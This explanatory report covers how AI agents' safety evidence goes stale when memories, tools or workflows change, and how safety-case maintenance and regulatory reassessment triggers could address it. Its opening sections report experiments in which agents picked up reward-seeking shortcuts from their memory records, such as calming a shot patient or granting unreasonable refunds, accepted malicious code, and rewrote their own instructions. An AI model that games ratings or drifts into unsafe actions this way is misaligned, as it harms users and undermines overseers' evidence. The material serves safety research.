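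Shao and colleagues then gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the rating each action had received. The records made some bad shortcuts look successful. In one medical case, the agent had earned good ratings for calming patients, so when a user reported being shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, none of the seven did so.

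The researchers wrote these records by hand for 40 cases, so the results show how models respond to a misleading history but not how often normal use produces one. In a further experiment, the history built up on its own as an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service. The researchers gave the agent ten test queries every ten rounds.

The agent's safety was stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, this was because the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. With one agent and ten queries per test, the exact round means little, but the suddenness is important because the earlier good results gave no warning. When Shao and colleagues trained models on data the models had generated, which changes the model itself and not just its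 memory, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

An agent's workflow can also change. Shao and colleagues used a program to optimise a coding agent's workflow for performance, and the resulting workflow generated three answers and chose the best. The agent refused 36.3% of harmful requests before the change and 5.6% afterwards. The selection step favoured the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

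### Agents that make or adopt tools

An agent that writes its own tools expands the set of actions it can take without a vendor's involvement. Shao and colleagues tested such agents on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could save a tool for it. The second was similar but needed more care, for example because the new archive contained a file path designed to overwrite part of the system. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the saved tool was defective, and sometimes it was sound but the agent left out a necessary check.

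Agents were worse at judging other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. That rate rose to 69.0% with an explicit instruction to assess the project's safety beforehand, but almost a third still got through.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory and tool experiments on eleven newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report last updated in February 2026. The report shares several authors with the original paper and uses the same kinds of test, so it is not an independent replication. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses without and with the misleading records for four of the models. Each figure comes from only about ten cases.

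| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In customer service, ten of the eleven models gave unsafe responses in at least 90% of cases once they had the records. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave none in any of the four fields. But testing it only with memories would have greatly overestimated its safety, because it reused its own tools unsafely in 40% of cases and accepted 86% of the malicious projects. Both rates were close to the middle of the range for all eleven models (24% to 56% and 82% to 95%, respectively).

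Warnings in the prompt worked for only some models. A reminder that outside code may be unsafe reduced Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of malicious projects to 3% and Gemini 3 Pro's to under 3%, but Kimi K2 still accepted 87%. For memory, a warning eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but left them at 100% in customer service. Two models behaved worse in sales after the warning.

An agent's changes to itself are not always harmful. Liu, Yu and colleagues also let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to agents based on four different models and tried 30 attacks with planted commands on each. The number of successful attacks fell for all four models, including from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B. This is probably because many Moltbook posts discussed security,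 so an agent on a different forum might have learned something else.

### Why a release date is a poor boundary

Developers commonly test a model before its release and attach the results to that version. If an agent keeps learning after release, those results describe only the agent as it was at release. Two copies of the purchasing agent could start out identical and differ within a week because a supplier praised one of them for paying early, even though both would still have the same model version and release date.

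Calendar time is also a poor measure of how much an agent has experienced. At 20 invoices a day, the purchasing agent would complete 60 tasks in three days, as many as the customer service agent had handled when its safety collapsed. In the four months that DeepMind proposed, it would complete about 2,400. An agent that handled one invoice a week would need more than a year to reach 60. The scaffold may also change in the meantime. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a finding that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day.

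It makes more sense to schedule tests by the number of tasks or new memories, and to run them on a copy of the agent with its current memory. A test after every ten tasks would have detected the customer service agent's collapse within ten rounds, or half a day at the purchasing agent's pace. But ten queries can reveal only a large change. If 5% of an agent's responses had become unsafe, all ten test responses would be safe about 60% of the time.

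Tying the test results to a hash of the agent's memory would not be practical by itself, because the memory may change with every task, which could void the results several times a day. The company could instead let the agent learn for a week, test a copy, and then either keep the new memories or restore the last version that passed. Restoring the old version would discard useful lessons along with bad ones.

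The company would also have to find everything the agent had changed. Liu, Yu and colleagues observed that agents built with OpenClaw, the framework used on Moltbook, stored what they learned in notes, logs, code, skill files and their core instructions. If the company restored only the notes, the agent could keep following a rule it had saved elsewhere.

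## Repairing a safety case after a change

After retesting a changed tool or agent, a company still has to work out which claims in its safety case the change affects. This is easy for the purchasing company, whose safety case has only a few claims. In a longer case, one change can undermine a claim many steps away in the argument, and the people making the change may never have read that part. Safety engineers have developed methods for finding the affected claims and repairing the case, mostly for reactors, aircraft and cars.

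### Drawing the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) lays out a safety argument as a diagram that shows what each claim depends on. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case that used GSN. The table lists its main elements, following the definitions in *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024), with examples from the purchasing agent.

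| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Unapproved payments cost less than €1,000 a year |
| Strategy | The way the argument splits a goal into smaller ones | Consider every tool that the agent can call |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | A week of tests on the dummy account |
| Context | Information that sets the scope of a claim | The current list of tools and their parameters |
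| Assumption | A statement that the argument takes as true | The bank pays a draft only after the clerk releases it |

Two kinds of line connect these elements. One links a goal to the smaller goals or evidence that support it, and the other links a goal or strategy to its context and assumptions. Engineers keep splitting goals until they can support each one directly with evidence. In the purchasing company's diagram, the top goal would depend on two smaller ones, "no tool moves money" and "the clerk checks every draft before releasing it".

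### The five steps

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, published a method for updating such arguments in 1999. They had talked to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who found it hard to recognise which changes mattered, to trace their indirect effects and to justify how much they had revised. The method has five steps:

1. Recognise a challenge to the safety case.
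2. Express it as a challenge to particular elements of the diagram.
3. Trace its impact through the rest of the argument.
4. Choose a recovery action.
5. Repair the argument from the top down.

A challenge to a safety case can be hard to recognise when no equipment has changed. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. The safety case assumes that drivers will respond to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. The assumption is then false, even though the buzzer still works. People who approve an agent's permission prompts can develop the same habit.

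In the second step, the engineer marks the affected elements with a cross. These are always requirements, evidence or context, because the argument takes all three from the outside world. For example, a new regulation challenges a requirement, a faulty test challenges evidence, and flying an aircraft beyond its operating limits challenges context.

The impact then spreads along the lines of the diagram. Faulty evidence casts doubt on the goals that rely on it, then on the goals above those. A change to context or an assumption spreads further, because it affects the goal it is attached to and every goal beneath that one. Suppose the top goal is that an aircraft is safe within its operating limits. The claims below it about the engines, wings and brakes also apply within those limits, even if they don't repeat the condition. If an airline starts flying higher than the limits allow, the old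 engine tests are still accurate, but they no longer describe the conditions in which the engines run.

This tracing finds claims that the change may affect. An engineer then has to decide which ones it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, so that a later reader can tell whether someone checked the claim.

The engineer chooses a recovery action by asking whether the company could accept a weaker requirement, restrict the context, find more evidence or redesign the system. Any of these may damage another part of the argument, so the engineer puts the proposed action through the same steps before adopting it.

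Damage spreads mostly upwards from evidence, but repair starts with the highest damaged claim. The engineer decides whether that claim still holds as written, then rewords the claims beneath it as necessary, and then updates the evidence.

### A flaw in a reactor's timing analysis

Kelly and McDermid apply the method to a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The safety case claims that the computer always responds within 5 seconds. A software tool analyzed the computer's code and calculated a longest possible response of 2.7 seconds, and the longest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers later discover a flaw in the tool.

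The flaw challenges the analysis results, so the 2.7-second claim loses its support. The 5-second claim above it is now in doubt, but it still has the tests behind it. The true worst case could be twice the longest measured time and still be within the limit:

2 × 2.4 = 4.8 seconds

A gap like this between what the evidence shows and what the claim requires is a safety margin. Kelly and McDermid compare it to a car's crumple zone because it absorbs a change before the change reaches the claims above. The second line of evidence also helps, because a flaw in the analysis tool does not affect a stopwatch. If both figures had come from the same faulty tool, the margin would have meant little.

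The engineers could therefore accept the weaker argument for a while and fix the analysis later. But tests alone are less convincing because they may miss the slowest path through the program. Kelly and McDermid consider it best to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. They find that this would damage nothing else, but that it works only if an assumption about how long each computer instruction takes remains true.

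Suppose the new analysis gives 2.9 seconds. Working from the top, the engineers leave the 5-second claim as it is, although the margin between the analysis and the limit has shrunk from 2.3 to 2.1 seconds. They then change 2.7 to 2.9 in the claim below and replace the old results with the new ones.

### The changed payment tool

The purchasing company can use the same method when its vendor adds `submit` to `draft_payment`. If the company compares hashes of tool definitions every day, it recognises the challenge on the day of the update, two weeks before the urgent email.

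The update challenges the context, because the list of parameters is out of date. It also challenges the evidence, because the company ran its tests and read the documentation before `submit` existed. Tracing these challenges leads to the claim that "no tool moves money", which is now false, and to the top goal. It also leads to the permission rule and the monitor, because their justifications depended on that claim. The supplier lookup is on the same list of tools, so the tracing leads to it too, but a person can quickly confirm and record that it still only reads data.

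Unlike the reactor engineers, the company has no margin and no second line of evidence. A single payment could exceed €1,000, and the clerk's check does not help if payments go out before the clerk sees them. The company therefore cannot postpone the repair, and should stop the agent from using `draft_payment` until the argument is sound again.

Accepting larger losses would defeat the purpose of the safety case, so the company keeps the top goal unchanged. It restricts the context by permitting only the three original parameters, and it repeats its tests on the new version. It also restricts the vendor's server to a separate bank account, as suggested earlier, which has no overdraft and holds only what the clerk transfers for an approved draft. This restriction adds an argument to the safety case that does not depend on the tool.

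| Part of the argument | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Unapproved payments cost less than €1,000 a year | The same |
| Claim about the tool | No tool moves money | No call that the permission system allows moves money |
| Context | The old definition of `draft_payment` | The new definition, identified by its hash, and three permitted parameters |
| Evidence | Vendor's documentation and a week of tests | The same tests on the new version, repeated nightly, and a test that the permission system blocks `submit` |
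| Second line of argument | None | An unapproved payment fails because the account is empty |

The company has to check this plan's side effects before adopting it. The clerk would have to make a transfer for every invoice as well as read it, and might read less carefully as a result. The account would also briefly hold money before each approved payment leaves, and a badly timed call could spend it. If the clerk funds one draft at a time, such a call could take at most the amount of one invoice. That could still be more than €1,000, so the company would need to cap these transfers and pay larger invoices another way.

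If the vendor later made sending the default, the claim about the tool would be false until the nightly test revealed it. During that time, the empty account would stop nearly all of the payments. The repaired claim states its own limits:

**No call that the permission system allows moves money, for the version of `draft_payment` with the recorded hash, as of last night's test.**

### Modules and safety contracts

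The purchasing company could reread its whole argument after each change, but rereading an aircraft's safety argument each time is impractical. Engineers can instead divide a large argument into modules, each covering one part of the system, and write down what each module relies on from the others. *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat) describes how an avionics industry group does this. The group gives each block of software its own module and tries to draw the boundaries so that likely changes stay inside one block. If a changed block still provides what the other modules rely on, engineers don't have to re-examine those modules.

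Jaradat and colleagues add numerical limits to these agreements. Their safety contracts record how much a value may change before someone has to re-examine the argument. They start from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could cause a particular failure, and calculate how much more likely each fault could become before the probability of that failure exceeds the permitted limit.

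The example is a hypothetical aircraft that is allowed to lose its braking commands on fewer than 33 flights per million. The estimated rate is 1.5 per million, which leaves a margin of 31.5 per million. The table shows what this margin allows for two of the faults if nothing else changes.

| Fault | Estimated rate per million flights | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| A checking unit wrongly reports a failure | 0.8 | 32.3 |
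| The electronics fail in one of two braking computers | 150 | about 145,000 |

The checking unit's failure rate can rise only about 40-fold, because the unit can cause the failure by itself. The failure rate of one computer's electronics could rise nearly 1,000-fold, because the other computer would also have to fail. An engineer who replaces either part can look up its limit without reading the rest of the argument. If the new rate is within the limit, the contract still holds and the engineer only updates the recorded figure.

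The same calculation works for a monitor. Suppose a company expects 20 attempts a year to make a bad payment, averaging €400 each, and its monitor misses 5% of them. The average annual loss is:

20 × €400 × 5% = €400

The average loss would reach €1,000 at a miss rate of 12.5%, so the contract requires the miss rate to stay below that. The earlier monitor caught only half of the harmful actions taken through a new tool. If a tenth of harmful actions used that tool, the overall miss rate would be 9.5% and the average loss €760, which is within the contract. If a fifth did, the miss rate would rise to 14% and the average loss to €1,120, which would break it.

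Each contract also assumes that no other fault becomes more likely. If two faults that can each cause the braking failure both increased by 20 in a million, either increase would be acceptable alone, but together they would bring the total to 41.5 in a million. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the other contracts after every change.

The contracts also apply only while the structure of the fault tree stays the same, and this condition limits their usefulness for agents the most. A slightly less accurate monitor changes a number in the tree, but `submit` adds a new way for money to leave, which no existing number describes. Jaradat and colleagues had also not yet developed the later steps of their technique, in which engineers use the contracts to update an argument.

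### Safety performance indicators

Contracts are useful only if someone measures the values in them. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes an SPI as a combination of a measurement of the product in use, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that depends on the measurement meeting the threshold.

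SPIs can measure harm or its warning signs. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives collisions as an example of harm and pedestrians missed by a single sensor as an example of a warning sign. It does not count smooth cornering as an SPI, because passengers may want it but safety does not depend on it. In slides on "live safety cases" for self-driving vehicles, Carlson treats a claim as potentially invalid once its indicator crosses the threshold.

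The purchasing company might use these:

| Claim | Measurement | Reopen the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested the current version of the tool | Hash of the tool's definition | It differs from the recorded one |
| The clerk reads each draft | Drafts per day | There are more than 40 |
| The monitor misses less than 12.5% of bad payments | Test cases caught, out of 50 | It catches fewer than 44 |
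| No permitted call moves money | Payments without an approved draft | There is even one |

The last indicator is the most direct, but it changes only after money has been lost. The others can give earlier warning, though not always reliably. For example, if the monitor's miss rate has risen to exactly 12.5%, its test will detect this only about 44% of the time, so the company would need more test cases or a stricter threshold.

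### Updating failure estimates from operation

An indicator that averages over all conditions can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate failure estimate for each situation in which a system operates, such as a clear day or a foggy evening. Each estimate starts out uncertain and becomes firmer as results arrive. With the settings they used in most of their tests, the formulas are:

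estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (trials + 2)

With no trials, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1, its maximum. If the system cannot determine which situation it is in, it divides each result among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if it assigns an 80% probability to rain and 20% to dry weather, it counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

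Herd and colleagues first tried this on a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles. They then applied it to a program that detects people in photographs taken from cars.

| Situation | People detected | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
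| Clear day | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 of 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure appears very certain, but it provides almost no information about fog, because only 22 of the 24,650 cases were foggy. An engineer who sees the separate figures can collect more foggy pictures or keep the car off the road in fog.

A company could treat each version of an agent's tools as a separate situation. Suppose the purchasing agent has handled 300 invoices before the vendor's update and 20 since, all without an unapproved payment. Pooling them gives an estimated success rate of 99.7%. The estimate for the new version alone is 21/22, or 95.5%, with an uncertainty of 0.09. This estimate is lower because the company has little evidence about the new version, and it doesn't show that the new version is worse.

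This method works only if the company knows the version has changed. Herd and colleagues found that wrongly adding results from clear days to the record for fog made the detector look better in fog than it was. Similarly, if the vendor changed the default of `draft_payment` without notice, the company would keep adding new results to the old version's long record of success. The method also needs a safe way to collect failures. Herd and colleagues suggest running a component in the background without letting it control anything, and the purchasing company could do something similar with its dummy account.

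### A pattern for AI systems that keep changing

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, bring several of these ideas together in a reusable outline for AI safety cases, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. They published it in January 2026 for systems whose models, data, scaffolds or tools keep changing. Its top claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U", and it has four supports:

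- The developer made the update through a formal procedure that controls changes and allows them to be reversed.
- Safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version.
- Safety performance indicators are within limits that the developer set in advance.
- Records show that someone revalidated and approved the updated safety case.

The test comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a small test can easily miss a serious decline. Suppose the purchasing agent made no unapproved payments in 300 test invoices before an update and three in 300 afterwards. This difference would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.25), although three such payments could easily cost more than €1,000. In a different pattern for comparing an AI system with an existing one, Lee and colleagues require evidence that any increase in risk is smaller than a stated amount. That requirement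 would be better here too, because a test could not meet it merely by being small.

The pattern also depends on somebody knowing about update U. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that outside suppliers may make model updates that the system owner doesn't control. If a vendor changes a tool without notice, nobody starts the change procedure or runs the comparison, and only the performance indicators might reveal a problem.

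Two other proposals concern what a safety case should cover. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim name the model versions, tools and operating conditions, and that the developer list the changes that require new tests or restrictions. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) is stricter and never counts evidence from one deployment towards another. This prevents a company from relying on outdated results, but if every tool update counted as a new deployment, the company would have to discard much evidence that is still valid.

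### The cost of maintenance

Tracing a change through a safety case usually flags far more claims than the change affects. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021) found this problem across existing maintenance methods in *Safety Case Maintenance*, which they believe was the first systematic review of those methods. They also found that companies still updated safety cases by hand, which was expensive and led to mistakes. The published methods gave guidance on making updates for only a few kinds of change.

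*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) shows how more detailed records can reduce the work of repairing a safety case. In its example, a designer removes a backup switch that stops a car's sliding door from opening above 15 km/h. The paper's basic algorithm marks eight elements of the safety case for revision and four for rechecking. If a revision takes two units of work for each element and for each name within it, and a recheck takes one unit, the total is 48 units. Linking each name in a claim to the part it refers to lowers the total to 28, because the engineer has to revise only the references to the missing switch.

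The wording of a claim also affects how much work a change causes. Suppose the door's software can report "open" or "closed", and a designer adds "stuck". A claim about what happens when the door is open is unaffected, but a claim about what happens when it is not closed now covers a new case. Similarly, the claim "no tool moves money" may need rechecking whenever a vendor adds anything, while a claim about calls with three named parameters is unaffected if the vendor adds a fourth.

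Kokaly and colleagues cite a study suggesting that engineers spend an average of 50 to 100 hours a year assessing the impact of changes. An agent with 20 servers could face about nine changes to registry records a month, or 108 a year. Within those hours, an engineer would have about 28 to 56 minutes for each change. That is enough time to dismiss a corrected spelling mistake, but probably not to retest a payment tool and rewrite part of the safety argument.

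### What tracing cannot find

If nobody wrote an assumption down, it does not appear in the diagram, and no method can trace a change to it. Kelly and McDermid observe that many safety cases treat context as common knowledge, so later engineers have to reconstruct it. The purchasing company might never have recorded that its bank credential could submit payments, because no tool used it that way at the time. The Ariane 5 inquiry recommended identifying implicit assumptions for the same reason.

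GSN also omits some connections between pieces of evidence. If a company used its list of tools to write the monitor's test cases, a change to the list makes the test results questionable, but the diagram may show the list and the results as unrelated. Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to resolve such connections before they start tracing.

Kokaly and colleagues' algorithm is particularly weak at handling additions. It can find existing claims that a new component affects, but it cannot determine what new claims the component requires. An agent's vendor may add tools and parameters much more often than a carmaker adds a door switch.

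Software can follow the lines in a diagram, and Kelly and McDermid consider such software vital for all but trivial cases, but it cannot generally judge whether an effect is real. Wei and colleagues present a prototype, demonstrated on an underwater vehicle, that connects a safety case to engineering models. The prototype can recheck claims automatically when a model changes, and can also use data from the running system. It does this for conditions that engineers have expressed in a form a computer can check. It is much harder to express "the clerk reads each draft carefully" that way than "the response time is below 5 seconds".

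### Use with AI agents

In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues criticised how safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to release a system. In other industries, they argue, a safety case covers a system's whole life, starting with its design. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not merely because test flights did not crash. They also cite an older complaint about safety "shelf-ware", documents that nobody uses once they are complete.

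The criticism is mostly fair, though some AI safety cases do cover the period after release. Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvements, and Google DeepMind limited its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to four months. But an expiry date does not provide a way to repair a case, and a tool can change on the first day. Feakins and colleagues' example includes controls after release, but it is an illustration, so it does not show whether a developer could keep such a case up to date.

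Agents may also change too quickly for methods that rely on people. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume that the system and the evidence about it are fairly stable, and that people manage any changes. But an agent may rewrite its own code, and another AI system may select or summarise the evidence about it. The paper still considers safety cases among the most important tools, provided that they become more dynamic.

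Most of this has yet to be tried on AI agents. Kelly and McDermid's example was a reactor, the safety contracts were for a hypothetical aircraft, and Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on a simulation and an image detector. Lee and colleagues designed their pattern for AI, but their only case study, of a system that helps a government evaluate contract bids, uses a different pattern. None of this work involved repairing the safety case of a real agent after one of its tools had changed.

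Few papers on validating agents focus on whether evidence stays valid over time. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, published up to March 2026, and found only 14 mainly about this question, compared with 105 mainly about how systems behave. One person did the screening, and the counts do not measure quality, but the difference is large. Mirto and colleagues describe how an agent can still appear to comply because its safety evidence stays on file after its tools have changed. They conclude that developers still lack a worked-out way to decide when a change to a tool's schema invalidates earlier evidence.

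## Rules for when developers must reassess

Regulators and AI companies have written rules for when a developer must review its safety evidence again. Each rule contains a reassessment trigger, an event or date fixed in advance that obliges someone to re-examine an oversight guarantee. Most existing triggers concern new or more capable models, and a change that an outside company makes to a tool would set off few of them.

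### Three designs

A rule can require reassessment on fixed dates or after certain events. It can also let an approver agree in advance to a range of changes, which then need only a routine test.

| | On a schedule | After a defined event | Approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The date settles when to start, and a senior person approves the result | Usually the developer, who judges whether the event counts | An approver sets the range, and the developer judges whether a change fits it |
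| What evidence is due? | A full reassessment | A new assessment of whatever the event affects | Results of tests chosen beforehand |
| May use continue meanwhile? | Usually | Usually, but a deliberate change may have to wait | Yes, and the new version can replace the old one once it passes |

For the purchasing agent, a review every six months would have had only about an 8% chance (14 days out of 182) of falling in the two weeks between the vendor's update and the urgent email. An event rule such as "reassess if a payment tool's definition changes" would have triggered a reassessment on the first day, provided that somebody was comparing definitions.

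Schedules can also lead to rushed work. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the history of its safety policy that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It believed the delay had improved the evaluations, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months.

But a scheduled review can cover problems that no event draws attention to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in a scheduled report in August 2026. For eleven months, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' chats. A trigger based on gains in model capability would not have exposed this problem, because it lay in where the safeguards ran.

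### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed public rules for AI models are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

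Before a company puts such a model on the market, it must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. In it, the company must explain why the model's systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, are acceptable, and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would no longer hold. Each company therefore sets some of its own triggers for reassessment.

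The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the listed conditions has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training, "access to additional tools" or more computing power when it answers.
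- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, for example because the tests no longer represent real use.

New tools, integrations and affordances therefore all count, but only if the change is material. The company makes that judgement first.

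If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change. If the update is needed for any other reason, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them after it becomes aware of the grounds for the update. It must then give the AI Office access to the new report within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

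A company must also provide an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as at least as safe as an approved reference model for every identified risk. A change of tools can rule out the first exception even if the model's weights are the same.

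Between full assessments, companies must run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. They may define these by time, computing power, user access or affordances, among other things. The Code doesn't require a company to withdraw a model while it investigates an outside change, but the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary if it concludes that the risks are no longer acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's risk management standard far beyond current industry practice.

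These rules would not have helped the purchasing company, because one manufacturer's unapproved payments are not a systemic risk and the chapter covers models, not the AI systems that customers build with them. But by Stein's count, public servers with payment tools became more than 30 times as common in thirteen months. Together, these servers might make a model's risk assessment materially wrong, even though no single one would. The Code's wording about integrations is broad enough to include this combined effect, but the model's developer would have to track the number of servers to notice it.

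### Plans that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally reviews a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. This is awkward for AI software that its maker wants to retrain regularly. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

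1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, testing and release, and states the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

If a later change is in the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again, and keeps the evidence on file. If the new version fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. For a change outside the plan, the ordinary rules require the manufacturer to seek approval if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer generally needs approval to change the plan, too.

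A 2019 FDA discussion paper proposed an early version of this idea, using the example of an app that helps dermatologists assess skin lesions in smartphone photographs. If the plan included other phones with suitable cameras, the maker could add them after running the agreed tests. The maker could not use the plan to offer the app directly to patients, because that would introduce risks nobody had considered when the FDA approved it.

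The FDA does most of its review before the developer makes the change. This suits a developer that can predict its own updates, but not a company that buys from a vendor and cannot predict the vendor's updates.

### Software updates for vehicles

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, requires vehicle manufacturers to have their procedures for managing software updates certified, but it does not require them to predict those updates. The certificate lasts for at most three years. In countries that apply the regulation, a vehicle model needs type approval, which is official confirmation that it meets the rules for brakes, steering and other systems. Certification is required because a software update could change those systems after the vehicle has been sold.

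Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update will:

- affect any system that has type approval
- add, alter or enable a function that was absent or switched off when the authority approved the vehicle
- affect any other system that the vehicle needs to keep operating safely

If the update affects what the authority approved, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority before releasing it. The authority may accept the change, ask for more tests, or require an extended or new approval. If the update doesn't affect the approval, the manufacturer can release it under its own certified procedures.

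The regulation also ties the approval to particular software, which is similar to content binding. Each regulated system can have an identification number, such as R79SWIN for steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79. The manufacturer must change the number when an update leads to an extended or new approval. It also keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, with data for checking that nobody has altered them.

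The main difference between the two regimes is that the FDA approves particular future changes in advance, while a vehicle authority approves in advance the manufacturer's way of sorting changes. Both leave the first judgement about each change to the manufacturer and can penalise it for getting that judgement wrong.

### Applying these ideas to an agent

The purchasing company could combine the two. Under its plan, it might accept corrected wording, faster servers and new fields in the supplier lookup's replies, as long as the agent then handles 300 invoices on the dummy account without sending a payment. The plan would not cover new parameters on payment tools, new tools or wider credentials. The vendor's new `submit` parameter would therefore fall outside the plan, and in the vehicle regulation's terms it is a function that was absent at the time of approval. The company would block the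 parameter until someone had approved it.

If the vendor changed the default instead, the company would see nothing to classify, so the plan also has to include the nightly test.

A more basic weakness of the comparison with cars and medical devices is that their manufacturers control when an update goes out, so they can test it first. When a vendor updates a remote server, the new version is already in use by the time a customer can compare definitions. The customer usually can't keep the old version while it investigates, so it can only block the tool or keep using it.

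### What AI companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve AI developers have published policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Three of the best-known developers take different approaches to reassessment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires a Risk Report on all of the company's publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, every three to six months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. If a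 report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is organised around capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. Under Version 3.0, from September 2025, a later version of an existing model needed a further risk assessment when it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

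Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, covers new models and changes in how OpenAI deploys existing ones. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

| Company | Trigger | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months have passed | Models and safeguards |
| Anthropic | Release of a significantly more capable model | Model |
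| Anthropic | An internal model could pose significantly greater risks | Model and place of deployment |
| Anthropic | A safeguard changes from what the last report described | Safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (Version 3.0) | First outside release of a new frontier model | Model and place of deployment |
| Google DeepMind (Version 3.0) | A later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Model |
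| OpenAI (Version 2) | Planned outside release of a new frontier model | Model and place of deployment |
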